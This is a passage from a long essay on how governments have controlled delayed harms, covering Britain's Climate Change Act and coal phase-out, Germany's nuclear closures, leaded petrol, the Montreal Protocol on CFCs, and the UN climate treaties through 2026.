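A government that promises to cut emissions in twenty years will probably be out of office when the cuts are due, and its successors will be tempted to break the promise. Economists call this time inconsistency. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 is an attempt at self-binding, which means limiting one's own later choices in advance. It set a target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 80% from 1990 levels by 2050, which Parliament tightened to net zero in 2019.

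The Act sets national carbon budgets for the years to 2050, each a legal cap on emissions over five years. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level of each budget, and whichever party is in power must put it into law about twelve years before it begins. The seventh, for 2038 to 2042, had to be law by the end of June 2026. Beament reports in *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040* that the Labour government proposed a cut of 87% from 1990 levels.

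No British parliament can bind the next one, so a simple majority could repeal the Act. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to do this if her party won the next election. Ward (2025) criticised the promise in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. According to Holder's *A decisive moment*, MPs comfortably approved the seventh carbon budget in June 2026, although the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed it. UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) lists a Conservative MP's motion to repeal the Act on the Commons timetable for 2 September. Such motions rarely become law. The Act still makes it harder to drop a target quietly, because its opponents have to win an election and then repeal it openly.

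Ministers now defend the law largely by pointing to an immediate harm. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Energy security, jobs and investment boost through climate action* gives three reasons for the level of the new budget. The first is protection from fuel price shocks, after the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and the last is avoiding climate disaster for future generations.

### How much policy did

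Coal's share of British electricity fell from about 40% in 2012 to 9% in 2016 and 1.8% in 2020. In 2013 the government introduced a carbon tax on power stations, known as the carbon price floor, because permits in the European Union's carbon market were too cheap for Britain to meet the targets in its Climate Change Act. It also subsidised wind and solar power. During the same years, electricity demand fell, gas became cheaper and old coal plants closed.

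The tax started at about £5 per tonne of carbon dioxide and reached £18 in 2015. Ministers had intended the total carbon price, including the price of a European permit, to reach £30 by 2020, but in 2014 they froze the tax at £18 after businesses complained about electricity costs. Even so, in 2016 British power companies paid about five times as much for carbon as their European competitors.

Leroutier (2021), in *Carbon Pricing and Power Sector Decarbonisation*, estimated the effect of the tax by comparing Britain with a "synthetic" Britain, a weighted average of other EU countries with similar power sectors. These countries had the same carbon market and air-pollution rules but no such tax. From 2013 to 2017, annual emissions from British power stations were on average 20 to 26% lower than in the synthetic Britain, a total saving of 143 to 191 million tonnes. At the lower estimate, about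 a third of the saving came from stations that stayed open and probably burned less coal and more gas. Another third came from the closure of some very polluting plants. The rest came from plants that European air-pollution rules had already put at risk and that the tax made more likely to close.

Green and Staffell (2021), in *The contribution of taxes, subsidies and regulations to British electricity decarbonisation*, tried to divide the credit among all the causes, which is difficult because their effects overlap. For example, closing coal plants might cut emissions by 30 million tonnes alone, a carbon tax by 20 million alone, and both together by 40 million. If the closures come first, they save 30 million tonnes and the tax adds 10 million. If the tax comes first, it saves 20 million and the closures add 20 million. The average over the two orders, called the Shapley value, is 25 million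 for the closures and 15 million for the tax, which add up to the correct total. Green and Staffell calculated these values for 14 changes, running a model of the British power market 16,384 times to cover every combination.

Annual emissions from British electricity fell by 109 million tonnes between 2012 and 2019, or about two-thirds. Green and Staffell divide the fall like this:

| Cause | Saving in 2019, million tonnes of carbon dioxide |
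|---|---|
| Less coal capacity and more renewable capacity | 57 |
| Higher carbon prices and lower demand | 39 |
| Changes in fuel prices | 11 |
| Warmer and sunnier weather | 2 |

Cheaper gas alone would have saved 17 million tonnes, but coal also became cheaper, which cancelled 6 million tonnes of that saving. Fuel prices therefore account for only about a tenth of this fall, though they explain much of the one in the 1990s. Climate policy explains only part of the rest, because some of the coal plants closed under sulphur rules and demand fell partly because of slow economic growth.

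The two studies' estimates of the effect of carbon pricing seem to conflict. Leroutier's estimate works out at 29 to 38 million tonnes a year for the British tax alone. Green and Staffell find a saving of 0.65 million tonnes for each extra pound on the carbon price, which gives roughly 20 million for the rise of about £30 in the combined British and European price. Much of the difference is probably because Leroutier's estimate includes plant closures caused by the tax, while Green and Staffell count closures as lost coal capacity and don't say why the plants closed. If so, the tax did more than Green and Staffell's figure suggests.

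Sources also disagree about what replaced the coal. Ember's *The UK's journey to a coal power phase out* (2024) says that Britain managed without switching to gas. Staffell, in *Measuring the progress and impacts of decarbonising British electricity*, found that gas had doubled its share of fossil-fuelled generation to 60% by 2016, and attributed this to the carbon price floor. Both can be right. Green and Staffell estimate that higher carbon prices replaced 32 terawatt-hours of coal power almost entirely with gas, while new wind and solar farms displaced about twice as much gas as coal. These shifts partly offset each other, so total gas use changed much less than it would have from either one alone.

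Consumers barely noticed the cost of the carbon price at the time. It added £18 per megawatt-hour, or 40%, to the wholesale price of electricity between 2012 and 2019, but cheaper fuel cancelled most of the increase. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made gas extremely expensive in 2022, and the government paid some owners to keep coal units on standby that winter, but the decline in coal power didn't reverse. Ministers had promised in 2015 to end coal power by 2025, and later brought the date forward to October 2024. The last coal station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, closed on time.

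### Old plants and young plants

Ratcliffe was 56 years old when it closed, and lock-in is weakest at the end of a plant's life. A plant that has been paid for is cheap to run until it needs a new filter or a major repair, and the owner then needs years of further operation to recover the cost. A carbon price that only reduces the profits of a ten-year-old plant can therefore lead the owner of a forty-year-old plant to close it.

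European pollution rules required the owners of British coal plants to choose, by the end of 2007, between fitting equipment to remove sulphur and running each plant for at most 20,000 more hours before closing it by the end of 2015. Owners of 6 gigawatts of coal capacity chose to close their plants. The rules were meant to prevent acid rain, and they would have done much less for the climate if Britain's plants had been new.

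In January 2008 a local council approved a new coal station at Kingsnorth in Kent, where protesters had already climbed the chimney of the existing plant. It would have been Britain's first new coal station in 24 years. In 2009 the government ruled out new coal stations that did not capture their carbon dioxide, and the developer, E.On, postponed the project and dropped it the next year. If the new station had opened around 2012, it would have been due to run until the middle of the century, and its owner would have had strong reason to oppose a closing date of 2024. Germany and the United States, by contrast, built many new coal plants around 2010.

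How unusual was Britain's speed? Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, searched the records of 105 countries from 1960 to 2018 for ten-year periods in which the use of coal, oil or gas for electricity fell. They measured each fall against the whole electricity system:

rate of decline = fall in the fuel's yearly output ÷ average total electricity supply

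If coal power falls from 150 to 40 terawatt-hours while total supply falls from 400 to 360, the rate is the drop of 110 divided by the average supply of 380, or about 29%. Dividing by total supply prevents the halving of a tiny source from appearing as a rapid decline. The study found 147 cases faster than 5% a decade, including some national pledges, and examined in detail the 43 in systems large enough to compare with world regions.

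British coal power fell by 30% between 2007 and 2017, the fastest decline in any large system. Ten of the eleven declines above 30% were in countries that produce less than 50 terawatt-hours a year, about a seventh of Britain's output. Coal power fell by 19% in the United States between 2008 and 2018, and by 11% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In France, oil fell by 23% in the decade after Messmer's announcement, and coal fell by 12% between 1979 and 1989. The only worldwide decline was a 5% fall in oil between 1977 and 1987, when power companies replaced it mainly with coal.

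Fast declines were usually easier because the country was small, its demand for electricity was growing slowly, or it could burn another fossil fuel in much the same equipment. Fear of losing fuel supplies motivated many of the fastest declines. Nearly all needed a capable state with a strong policy. Britain had been weakening its coal industry since the 1980s, so its record decade of decline came after about thirty years of preparation.

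Meeting climate targets would be harder. In scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C without greatly exceeding it first, coal power in Asia falls by a median of 31% between 2020 and 2030, while demand for electricity grows by 27%. Two-thirds of these scenarios have no precedent in any large system. The average British coal plant was 35 years old in 2007, whereas the average Chinese one was 12 when Vinichenko and colleagues wrote, so its owner had decades of income to lose. A faster change can't be ruled out from the study's data, which stop in 2018, and solar power has become much cheaper since. But the scenarios also have coal power falling by 19% worldwide this decade. Coal's share of the world's electricity was about 35% in 2020 and 33% in 2025, so the world will almost certainly fall short of that decline.

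### Germany closes its reactors first

Germany used similar powers against a different risk. A government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, but Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan in March 2011, Merkel reversed course. Eight reactors closed permanently that year, and the Bundestag voted by a large majority to close the other nine by the end of 2022. When Russia cut off gas supplies in 2022, the government let the last three run only a few months longer, until 15 April 2023. A 2020 law allows coal plants to run until 2038.

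Reactor accidents and long-lasting nuclear waste are real dangers, but coal does far more damage. It warms the climate, and its air pollution kills people every year. By most estimates, coal causes hundreds of times as many deaths as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), estimated that coal plants and imports replaced most of the nuclear output Germany lost, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from early deaths caused by air pollution.

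Defenders of the policy answer that the movement against nuclear power also gave Germany its early subsidies for wind and solar, which helped make both cheap worldwide, and that coal's share of German electricity still fell by about half between 2010 and 2024. This is a fair account of the politics, but it doesn't justify closing reactors before coal plants. German reactors produced about 140 terawatt-hours in 2010, and German coal plants produced a little over 100 in 2024. If Germany had maintained its reactors and built the same wind and solar farms, it could have nearly eliminated coal power by now. But nuclear power had few defenders left after Fukushima, while mining regions, companies and unions defended coal.

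### Emissions counted elsewhere

Moving emissions abroad explains little of the fall in Britain's electricity emissions. Green and Staffell calculate that imported power cut British emissions by 37 million tonnes from 2012 to 2019 and added 9.4 million tonnes in neighbouring countries, where much of the power came from cleaner sources.

The saving from burning wood is more doubtful. Drax, once Britain's largest coal station, converted four of its six units to burn wood pellets, mostly from North America. These units supply about 4% of the country's electricity. International accounting rules do not count the carbon dioxide from burning wood as a power-station emission, on the grounds that it belongs in the accounts for forests and that new trees can absorb it. Green and Staffell credit conversions like this with 10 of the 109 million tonnes, on the assumption that regrowth cancels the emissions.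 If the trees take many decades to grow back, much of that saving will not exist until they do.

Imported goods account for the largest share of the emissions Britain has shifted abroad. British electricity demand fell partly because factories that used a lot of it closed or moved overseas, and the previous section gave Fressoz's estimate of the coal burned abroad to make Britain's imports. Official figures that include imported goods still show a fall in Britain's carbon footprint since 2007, but a smaller one than the domestic figures show. Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee warned in March 2026 against confusing decarbonisation with deindustrialisation, according to Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government*.

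### Answers to the four questions

For the risk to France's oil supply, the answer to all four questions is yes. The harm was obvious, and the government and EDF decided to build reactors in response. High prices would have driven power companies away from oil in any case, but in much of the world they turned to coal, while France turned to nuclear power. EDF kept building despite heavy debt and surplus electricity. For warming, the answer to the first question is no, and the drop in emissions was a lucky side effect.

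Germany's closure of its reactors also passes all four tests. The government foresaw a danger, the Bundestag acted on it, working reactors closed early, and an energy crisis delayed the final closures by less than four months. People can therefore control an energy system in this sense and still act on the smaller danger first.

Britain's dash for gas fails the second and third questions where warming is concerned. The exit from coal after 2008 does much better. Parliament acted on a known, delayed harm, and Leroutier's comparison with other countries is good evidence that the carbon tax changed the outcome. It is less clear whether the policy held when it became costly. Ministers froze the tax as soon as business complained, but they kept it, and coal power still ended on schedule after the gas shock of 2022. The exit deserves a yes on all four questions, though conditions were unusually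 favourable. The plants were old, the miners had gone, demand was falling and cheaper fuel hid the cost. The next cuts have to come from boilers and cars, and the Environmental Audit Committee has warned that the public may stop consenting if people feel the costs early and unevenly and see the benefits late.

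## Leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals

In the 1920s the American engineer Thomas Midgley helped General Motors develop tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that poisoned people for most of the century. He also helped it develop the first of the chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, a family of cheap and apparently safe refrigerants that turned out to deplete the ozone layer. Both harms built up for decades before governments ended nearly all use of the products. Neither phase-out required giving up a fuel, but governments have not controlled any other delayed harm of this size more successfully.

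### The warning of 1925

In December 1921 Midgley found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped knock, the uneven burning of petrol that rattles an engine and wastes power. General Motors' researchers knew that ethanol also worked, but the company could patent the lead additive, while ethanol was something anyone could make. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl company to sell the additive.

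*Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports that in October 1924 workers at Standard Oil's refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, developed convulsions, and five died. Other workers had already died at plants in Ohio and New Jersey. New York City banned leaded petrol, Ethyl suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General called a conference for 20 May 1925.

Better ventilation could protect the workers, who had handled the concentrated additive. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, was more worried about exhaust fumes in the streets. In a speech that April, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he correctly warned that lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

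The conference passed the question to a committee of experts, who had about seven months to answer it. They examined 252 drivers, garage workers and others, found no clear cases of poisoning from leaded petrol, and reported in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban. They also warned that harm might take longer to appear and urged the government to fund further research. The government did not fund it, and sales resumed.

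Instead, the companies that made and sold the additive funded a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati run by Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser. The laboratory dominated American research on the subject for about forty years. Kehoe found lead in everyone he tested, including Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic but ate from lead-glazed pottery. He concluded that some lead in the body was natural and that people excreted any extra as long as they stayed below a safe threshold.

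In the 1950s Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from the air kept contaminating his samples. He built an ultra-clean laboratory and used the same methods on seawater and polar ice. Greenland snow from the 1960s contained hundreds of times as much lead as ice from 800 BC, and the steepest rise came after 1940. In 1965 Patterson estimated that the average American's body held about 100 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe could not tell what level was natural because everyone he compared had been exposed to lead pollution.

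### Catalytic converters and the American phase-down

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by about 90%. They fitted catalytic converters, in which a thin coating of platinum or a similar metal helps turn the pollutants into less harmful gases. Lead covers the metal and ruins it, so the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol by July 1974, in time for the 1975 cars. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed unleaded petrol.

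That rule was meant to protect converters, and older cars could still burn leaded petrol. In December 1973 the EPA issued another rule, on health grounds, that required refiners to cut the lead in all their petrol in stages, from about 2 grams a gallon to 0.5. The agency had commissioned a scientific assessment from the National Research Council, but several panel members and advisers had ties to the oil and lead industries. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the EPA did not rely on the resulting 1972 report, while the lead industry used it to tell the public that leaded petrol was harmless. Ethyl challenged the rule in court and lost in 1976 by five votes to four.

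The national health survey had meanwhile begun to measure lead in Americans' blood. Between early 1976 and early 1980 the average fell by 37%, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, closely following the fall in the amount of lead refiners used. The effect was much larger than most experts had expected. In 1982 the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead in petrol, but tightened them after seeing the new evidence. A further rule cut the limit to 0.1 grams a gallon from January 1986, after the EPA calculated that the benefits would be several times the cost. The average blood level for the whole population was 2.8 by 1988–91. Among children under six it fell from about 15 in the late 1970s to about 0.8 in the 2010s. Food companies stopped sealing cans with lead solder during the same period, so petrol doesn't explain the whole drop.

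By the 1980s most rich countries had restricted leaded petrol, but 117 countries still used it in 2002, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). UNEP and its partners then ran a campaign that paid for technical advice, blood tests and publicity, and sub-Saharan Africa stopped using leaded petrol in 2006. In 2010 Innospec, the main remaining producer of the lead additive, admitted bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. Algeria was the last country to stop. Its energy ministry had planned to go on selling leaded petrol until the end of 2021, but stocks ran out by July, according to Fuels and Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*.

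UNEP estimates that the worldwide ban on leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year, but this is a rough figure extrapolated from a few well-studied countries. The fall in blood lead levels is much better evidence of the ban's benefit.

Countries achieved all of this without a treaty. Lead from exhaust settles mostly near the road, so a country that bans leaded petrol protects its own children, whatever its neighbours do. Blood lead also falls within months, early enough for the officials who ordered the ban to see the result. A country cannot protect itself from ozone depletion by acting alone, and the ozone layer recovers too slowly for the officials who ban the chemicals to see the result.

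### From spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases that could poison people or catch fire. CFCs did neither, and manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, foam, solvents and above all spray cans. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere, which made them safe to handle but also lets them last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would happen there. Strong ultraviolet light breaks the molecules apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

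Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is unchanged at the end of the reaction, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss from CFCs.

*Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), describes what followed. An executive at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told the US Senate that the theory was "purely speculative". American consumers nevertheless cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most of them. Canada and the Scandinavian countries adopted similar bans. These measures cost very little, because people could use pump sprays and roll-on deodorants instead. Most European governments refused to follow, and Britain, home of the large CFC producer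 Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), led the opposition. By 1982 American negotiators were saying that they would not have banned CFC aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

Two scientific findings changed the politics. In 1985 British researchers reported that the ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% since 1957, a loss that no model had predicted. In 1986 an international review led by NASA concluded that growing CFC use would cause large losses elsewhere. DuPont endorsed international limits that year. Inside the Reagan administration, the EPA supported deep cuts and budget officials opposed them. The president's economic advisers then calculated that preventing skin cancer deaths would be worth far more than the controls would cost, and Reagan, who had had skin cancers removed, sided with the EPA.

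In September 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve CFC use by 1998, a compromise between the American proposal for a 95% cut and the European proposal for a freeze. They didn't have proof that CFCs had caused the ozone hole until March 1988.

### How the treaty works

The 1987 targets would not have saved the ozone layer, because CFCs last so long that even halved emissions would have kept adding chlorine to the stratosphere. But the members had agreed to review the targets regularly in light of new scientific assessments. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can speed up the cuts for everyone, without each parliament having to ratify the change. In London in 1990, they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Both meetings also added chemicals to the list, which did require ratification.

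The treaty also bans members from trading the controlled chemicals, or products that contain them such as refrigerators, with countries that have not joined. Members also threatened to ban goods from those countries that were made using the chemicals, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. A country that stayed out in the hope of attracting CFC factories would have had few customers. This discouraged free riding and encouraged exporting countries to join early.

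China and India objected that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had caused over 90% of the problem. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years, during which they could increase their use of the chemicals up to a fixed limit. China and India still did not join until the London meeting set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay for new equipment and training. The fund has helped 127 developing countries collect and manage used and unwanted chemicals, according to KT Press' *Rwanda PM* (2026).

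The small number of producers made this easier. DuPont made about half of the CFCs sold in the United States, but CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. The company could afford to lose the business, and it had the laboratories to develop replacements, which would probably sell for more. A global limit would also stop foreign competitors from undercutting the replacements with CFCs. ICI came to the same view by 1990, and British policy changed with it.

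### Montreal and Kyoto

Sunstein compares the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions from rich countries only. The American Senate unanimously approved Montreal and unanimously made clear that it would not accept Kyoto. Sunstein attributes the difference to American officials having a rough idea of each treaty's costs and benefits to their own country, which looked completely different for the two treaties. The table shows these estimates in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto.

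| | Montreal, all members comply | Montreal, US acts alone | Kyoto, all members comply | Kyoto, US acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| Net | 3,554 | 1,352 | −313 | −325 |

The EPA made the Montreal estimates, and calculated that the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. American diplomats pushed for a treaty because other countries' cuts would more than double the benefit to Americans at no extra cost to them. The Kyoto figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. They expected the treaty to reduce warming in 2100 by only 0.03°C, because it asked for small cuts and left out China and India. They estimated that the world as a whole would also lose from it, with benefits of $96 billion and costs of at least $217 billion.

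The two sets of numbers are less comparable than they look. The EPA counted skin cancer deaths up to 2165 and used a low discount rate, which gave distant deaths much more weight. Nordhaus and Boyer used higher rates, and later studies have found much more damage from warming. Still, the gap is too large for these differences to close easily. The Montreal benefits would exceed the cost even if the EPA had overstated them a hundredfold, whereas Kyoto's benefits to the United States would have to be 27 times larger to cover the cost.

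The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw (2008) replied that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change, and that Sunstein had underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than cause ozone depletion. The first objection may be a good reason to ignore the Kyoto figures when deciding what governments should do, but Sunstein could still be right about why they acted as they did. The range of activities that produce greenhouse gases helps to explain why cutting them looked so expensive.

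Britain's behaviour supports Sunstein's argument. Orszag and Dinan (2008) also point out in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain was reluctant to limit CFCs but keen to limit greenhouse gases, while the United States took the opposite positions. In the 1980s Britain had ICI's exports to protect. By 1997 its greenhouse gas emissions were already 5% below their 1990 level, largely because of the dash for gas, so a promise to cut them cost it less.

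### How much was known about substitutes

A common explanation for the Montreal Protocol's success is that companies already had cheap substitutes for CFCs, and governments only formalised a change that would have happened anyway. Sunstein leans towards this view, writing that American manufacturers had already started moving to safe alternatives. European officials suspected at the time that American companies had developed these alternatives in secret.

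The economist Eugenie Dugoua tested this explanation in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023). Chemists had known for decades which molecules might replace CFCs. These were shaped like CFCs but had hydrogen in place of some or all of the chlorine, and some of the first patents on them date from the 1930s. But in 1987 companies were producing only two of the main candidates. One was too toxic for many uses, and the other would have required new refrigeration equipment. For the rest, companies still had to test whether the chemicals were poisonous, find a way to make them in bulk and adapt the machines that would use them. DuPont and others had begun this work in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981, because the substitutes would have cost two to five times as much as CFCs and no regulation seemed likely.

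Dugoua listed 14 possible substitutes and counted the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned each one. The counts were low and nearly flat until 1987, then rose steeply. To check whether the rise was part of a general boom in chemistry, Dugoua compared the substitutes with 28 industrial chemicals that had followed a similar trend before 1987 but had nothing to do with ozone. Patents mentioning the substitutes rose by about 400% relative to these chemicals, and articles rose by about 500%. A more cautious method, which compared the 14 substitutes as a group with a weighted average of other chemicals, gave increases of about 135% for patents and 180% for articles.

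Dugoua found in the monthly figures that patenting grew gradually after the treaty was signed, without the immediate rush that would have occurred if companies had been hiding finished inventions. Firms that had never patented anything on these substitutes before received 43% of the later patents. DuPont and its rival Allied did file a few important patents within weeks of the signing, so they probably had a small head start.

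Patent counts can't separate the effect of the treaty from that of the scientific proof that came six months later, which would have led companies to expect stricter rules anyway. Public pressure on brands is unlikely to be the main cause, because Dugoua found the same sharp rise for substitutes used only in industrial processes that consumers never see. Her estimates cover all the agreements up to 1992, not just the one signed in 1987.

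The common explanation is therefore about half right. In 1987 companies could make the first cuts cheaply by recycling CFCs, wasting less and changing a few products, and the treaty required little more. Companies had promising substitutes for the remaining uses but no finished products. Once the treaty guaranteed a market, they developed those products, and in 1990 governments could agree to the complete phase-out they had been unable to negotiate in 1987. Even a substitute that cost several times as much as a CFC added little to the price of a refrigerator, because each one contains only a small amount of refrigerant.

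Similarly, refiners could already improve petrol without lead by processing it further, for a few cents a gallon at most, but they had little reason to do so until the EPA limited lead.

Some of the substitutes also caused delayed harm. Hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs by 80% or more over the following decades. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that full compliance would avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. CFCs also warm the planet, and by one well-known estimate, by 2010 the original treaty had prevented several times the greenhouse gas emissions that the Kyoto Protocol was designed to prevent.

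### Recovery and cheating

Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly, because CFCs released before the phase-out are still in the air. If current policies continue, it should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. These dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment. The next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

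The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest since the early 1990s, while the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, mainly because the ring of winds around Antarctica was unusually strong. The 2026 hole reached 10.5 million square miles. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes a NASA scientist's estimate that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine had still been at its 2000 level. A more lasting problem is that the treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, on the assumption that hardly any escapes. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research suggesting that leaks from these uses, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay recovery by up to a decade.

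The most serious known case of cheating involved CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, which no country was supposed to produce after 2010. In 2018 scientists at monitoring stations found that emissions had been rising since about 2012. Researchers compared measurements in South Korea and Japan with wind patterns and traced around half or more of the increase to eastern China. Foam makers there had apparently gone back to CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative, which is further evidence that substitutes didn't win on price alone. China closed illegal producers, and emissions soon returned to their earlier level. *Cooling Paradox Must Be Addressed* (2021) reports that the treaty's scientific panel expects no significant effect on the ozone layer's recovery but warned of large gaps in the monitoring network. Reported emissions of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that escapes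 from chemical plants, now also fail to match measurements.

Funding is also falling. In November 2026 the members agreed to give the Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). That is 28% less than the record $965 million for the previous three years, and well below the $1.2 to $1.7 billion that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated was needed.

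### How late control came

Henderson's warning about lead came 48 years before the EPA's health rule and 96 years before Algeria sold its last leaded petrol. For ozone, only 13 years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the treaty. One reason for the difference is who paid for the research. Kehoe's laboratory had little competition in lead research for decades, whereas NASA and national science academies began testing the ozone theory almost at once. The public could also picture the ozone hole more easily than a child's loss of a few IQ points.

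In 1925 the American government had a clear warning about lead and an identifiable body to act on it, but that body let sales resume. From 1973 the answer to all four questions is yes. Catalytic converters would eventually have removed most lead from American petrol as drivers scrapped their old cars, but the EPA's health rules removed it years earlier. The limits also survived a lawsuit and an administration that wanted less regulation.

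The Montreal Protocol also passes, and more clearly on foresight than any other case so far, because governments began to act on a chemical theory before anyone had measured the damage. Dugoua's evidence and the return to CFC-11 in China suggest that prices alone would not have achieved the same result. Members have kept to the protocol for almost forty years, though the cost never became high enough to test them severely. Refiners removed an additive from petrol and chemical companies changed the gas in refrigerators, while people went on driving and refrigerating food. Carbon dioxide is harder to remove because it comes from burning the fuel itself.

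## The UN climate treaties from 1992 to 2026

Governments began negotiating a climate treaty in 1991, less than four years after they signed the Montreal Protocol, and meant to follow the same sequence. They would agree on a general convention, add a protocol with targets, and tighten the targets as the science improved. They completed the first two steps, but the protocol's targets have since expired, and each country sets its own under the agreement that replaced the protocol.

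### From binding targets to pledges

Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change at Rio de Janeiro in 1992. It commits them to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but does not define "dangerous". Rich countries also agreed to a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to the 1990 level by 2000, but American emissions rose by about 15%.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialised countries binding emissions targets for 2008 to 2012, which averaged about 5% below 1990 levels. Developing countries had none, because they were poor and had caused little of the warming so far. President Clinton signed the protocol but never submitted it to the Senate, which was sure to reject it, and in 2001 President George W. Bush abandoned it. Other countries went ahead, and it came into force in 2005.

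As a penalty, the Kyoto Protocol required a country that missed its target to make up the shortfall in the next period, with 30% added. But the next period's targets had not been set, and a country could decline to take one. Canada was going to miss its target by a wide margin, so in 2011 it announced that it was leaving the protocol, and it faced no penalty. Japan and Russia stayed but refused new targets.

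Governments intended the 2009 Copenhagen conference to produce a successor to the Kyoto Protocol that covered every country. In its last hours the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short accord, but a few countries, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Sudan, refused to accept it, and the conference "took note" of it instead of adopting it. Under the accord each country would write its own pledge, an idea that became the basis of the Paris Agreement of 2015.

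In Paris nearly every government agreed to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Each country must submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and renew it every five years, but it has no legal duty to meet the pledge. American negotiators wanted this arrangement because a binding emissions target would have needed the Senate's approval. The United States still left in November 2020 under Donald Trump, rejoined three months later under Joe Biden, and left again in January 2026 under Trump. That month Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 convention.

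No conference called for a move away from all fossil fuels until 2023, when governments meeting in Dubai asked countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". In 2025, at Belém in Brazil, many governments wanted a roadmap for that transition. Negotiators heard that Saudi Arabia and Russia would not accept one, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *COP30 decisions*, and later drafts left it out. Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025) reports that the conference ended with only a voluntary plan. Most countries had also submitted their newest Paris pledges late, and the pledges together fell short of the agreement's goals, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025).

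### The consensus rule

The conferences take decisions by consensus, so any one of nearly 200 countries can block an agreement, as Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale* explains. Consensus is the default because governments have never adopted a voting rule. They failed to agree on one at the first conference, in 1995, partly because Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed majority voting.

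Consensus means that no country formally objects when the president brings down the gavel, though presidents have sometimes ignored an objection. Mexico's foreign minister overruled Bolivia at Cancún in 2010, and the Qatari president of the talks overruled Russia at Doha in 2012. A president can do this to one isolated country, but hardly to a large bloc or to a country whose cooperation everyone needs. The Montreal Protocol's members, by contrast, can fall back on a two-thirds vote. Countries at the 2026 conference could not reach consensus on an agenda item about how the conference takes decisions, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026).

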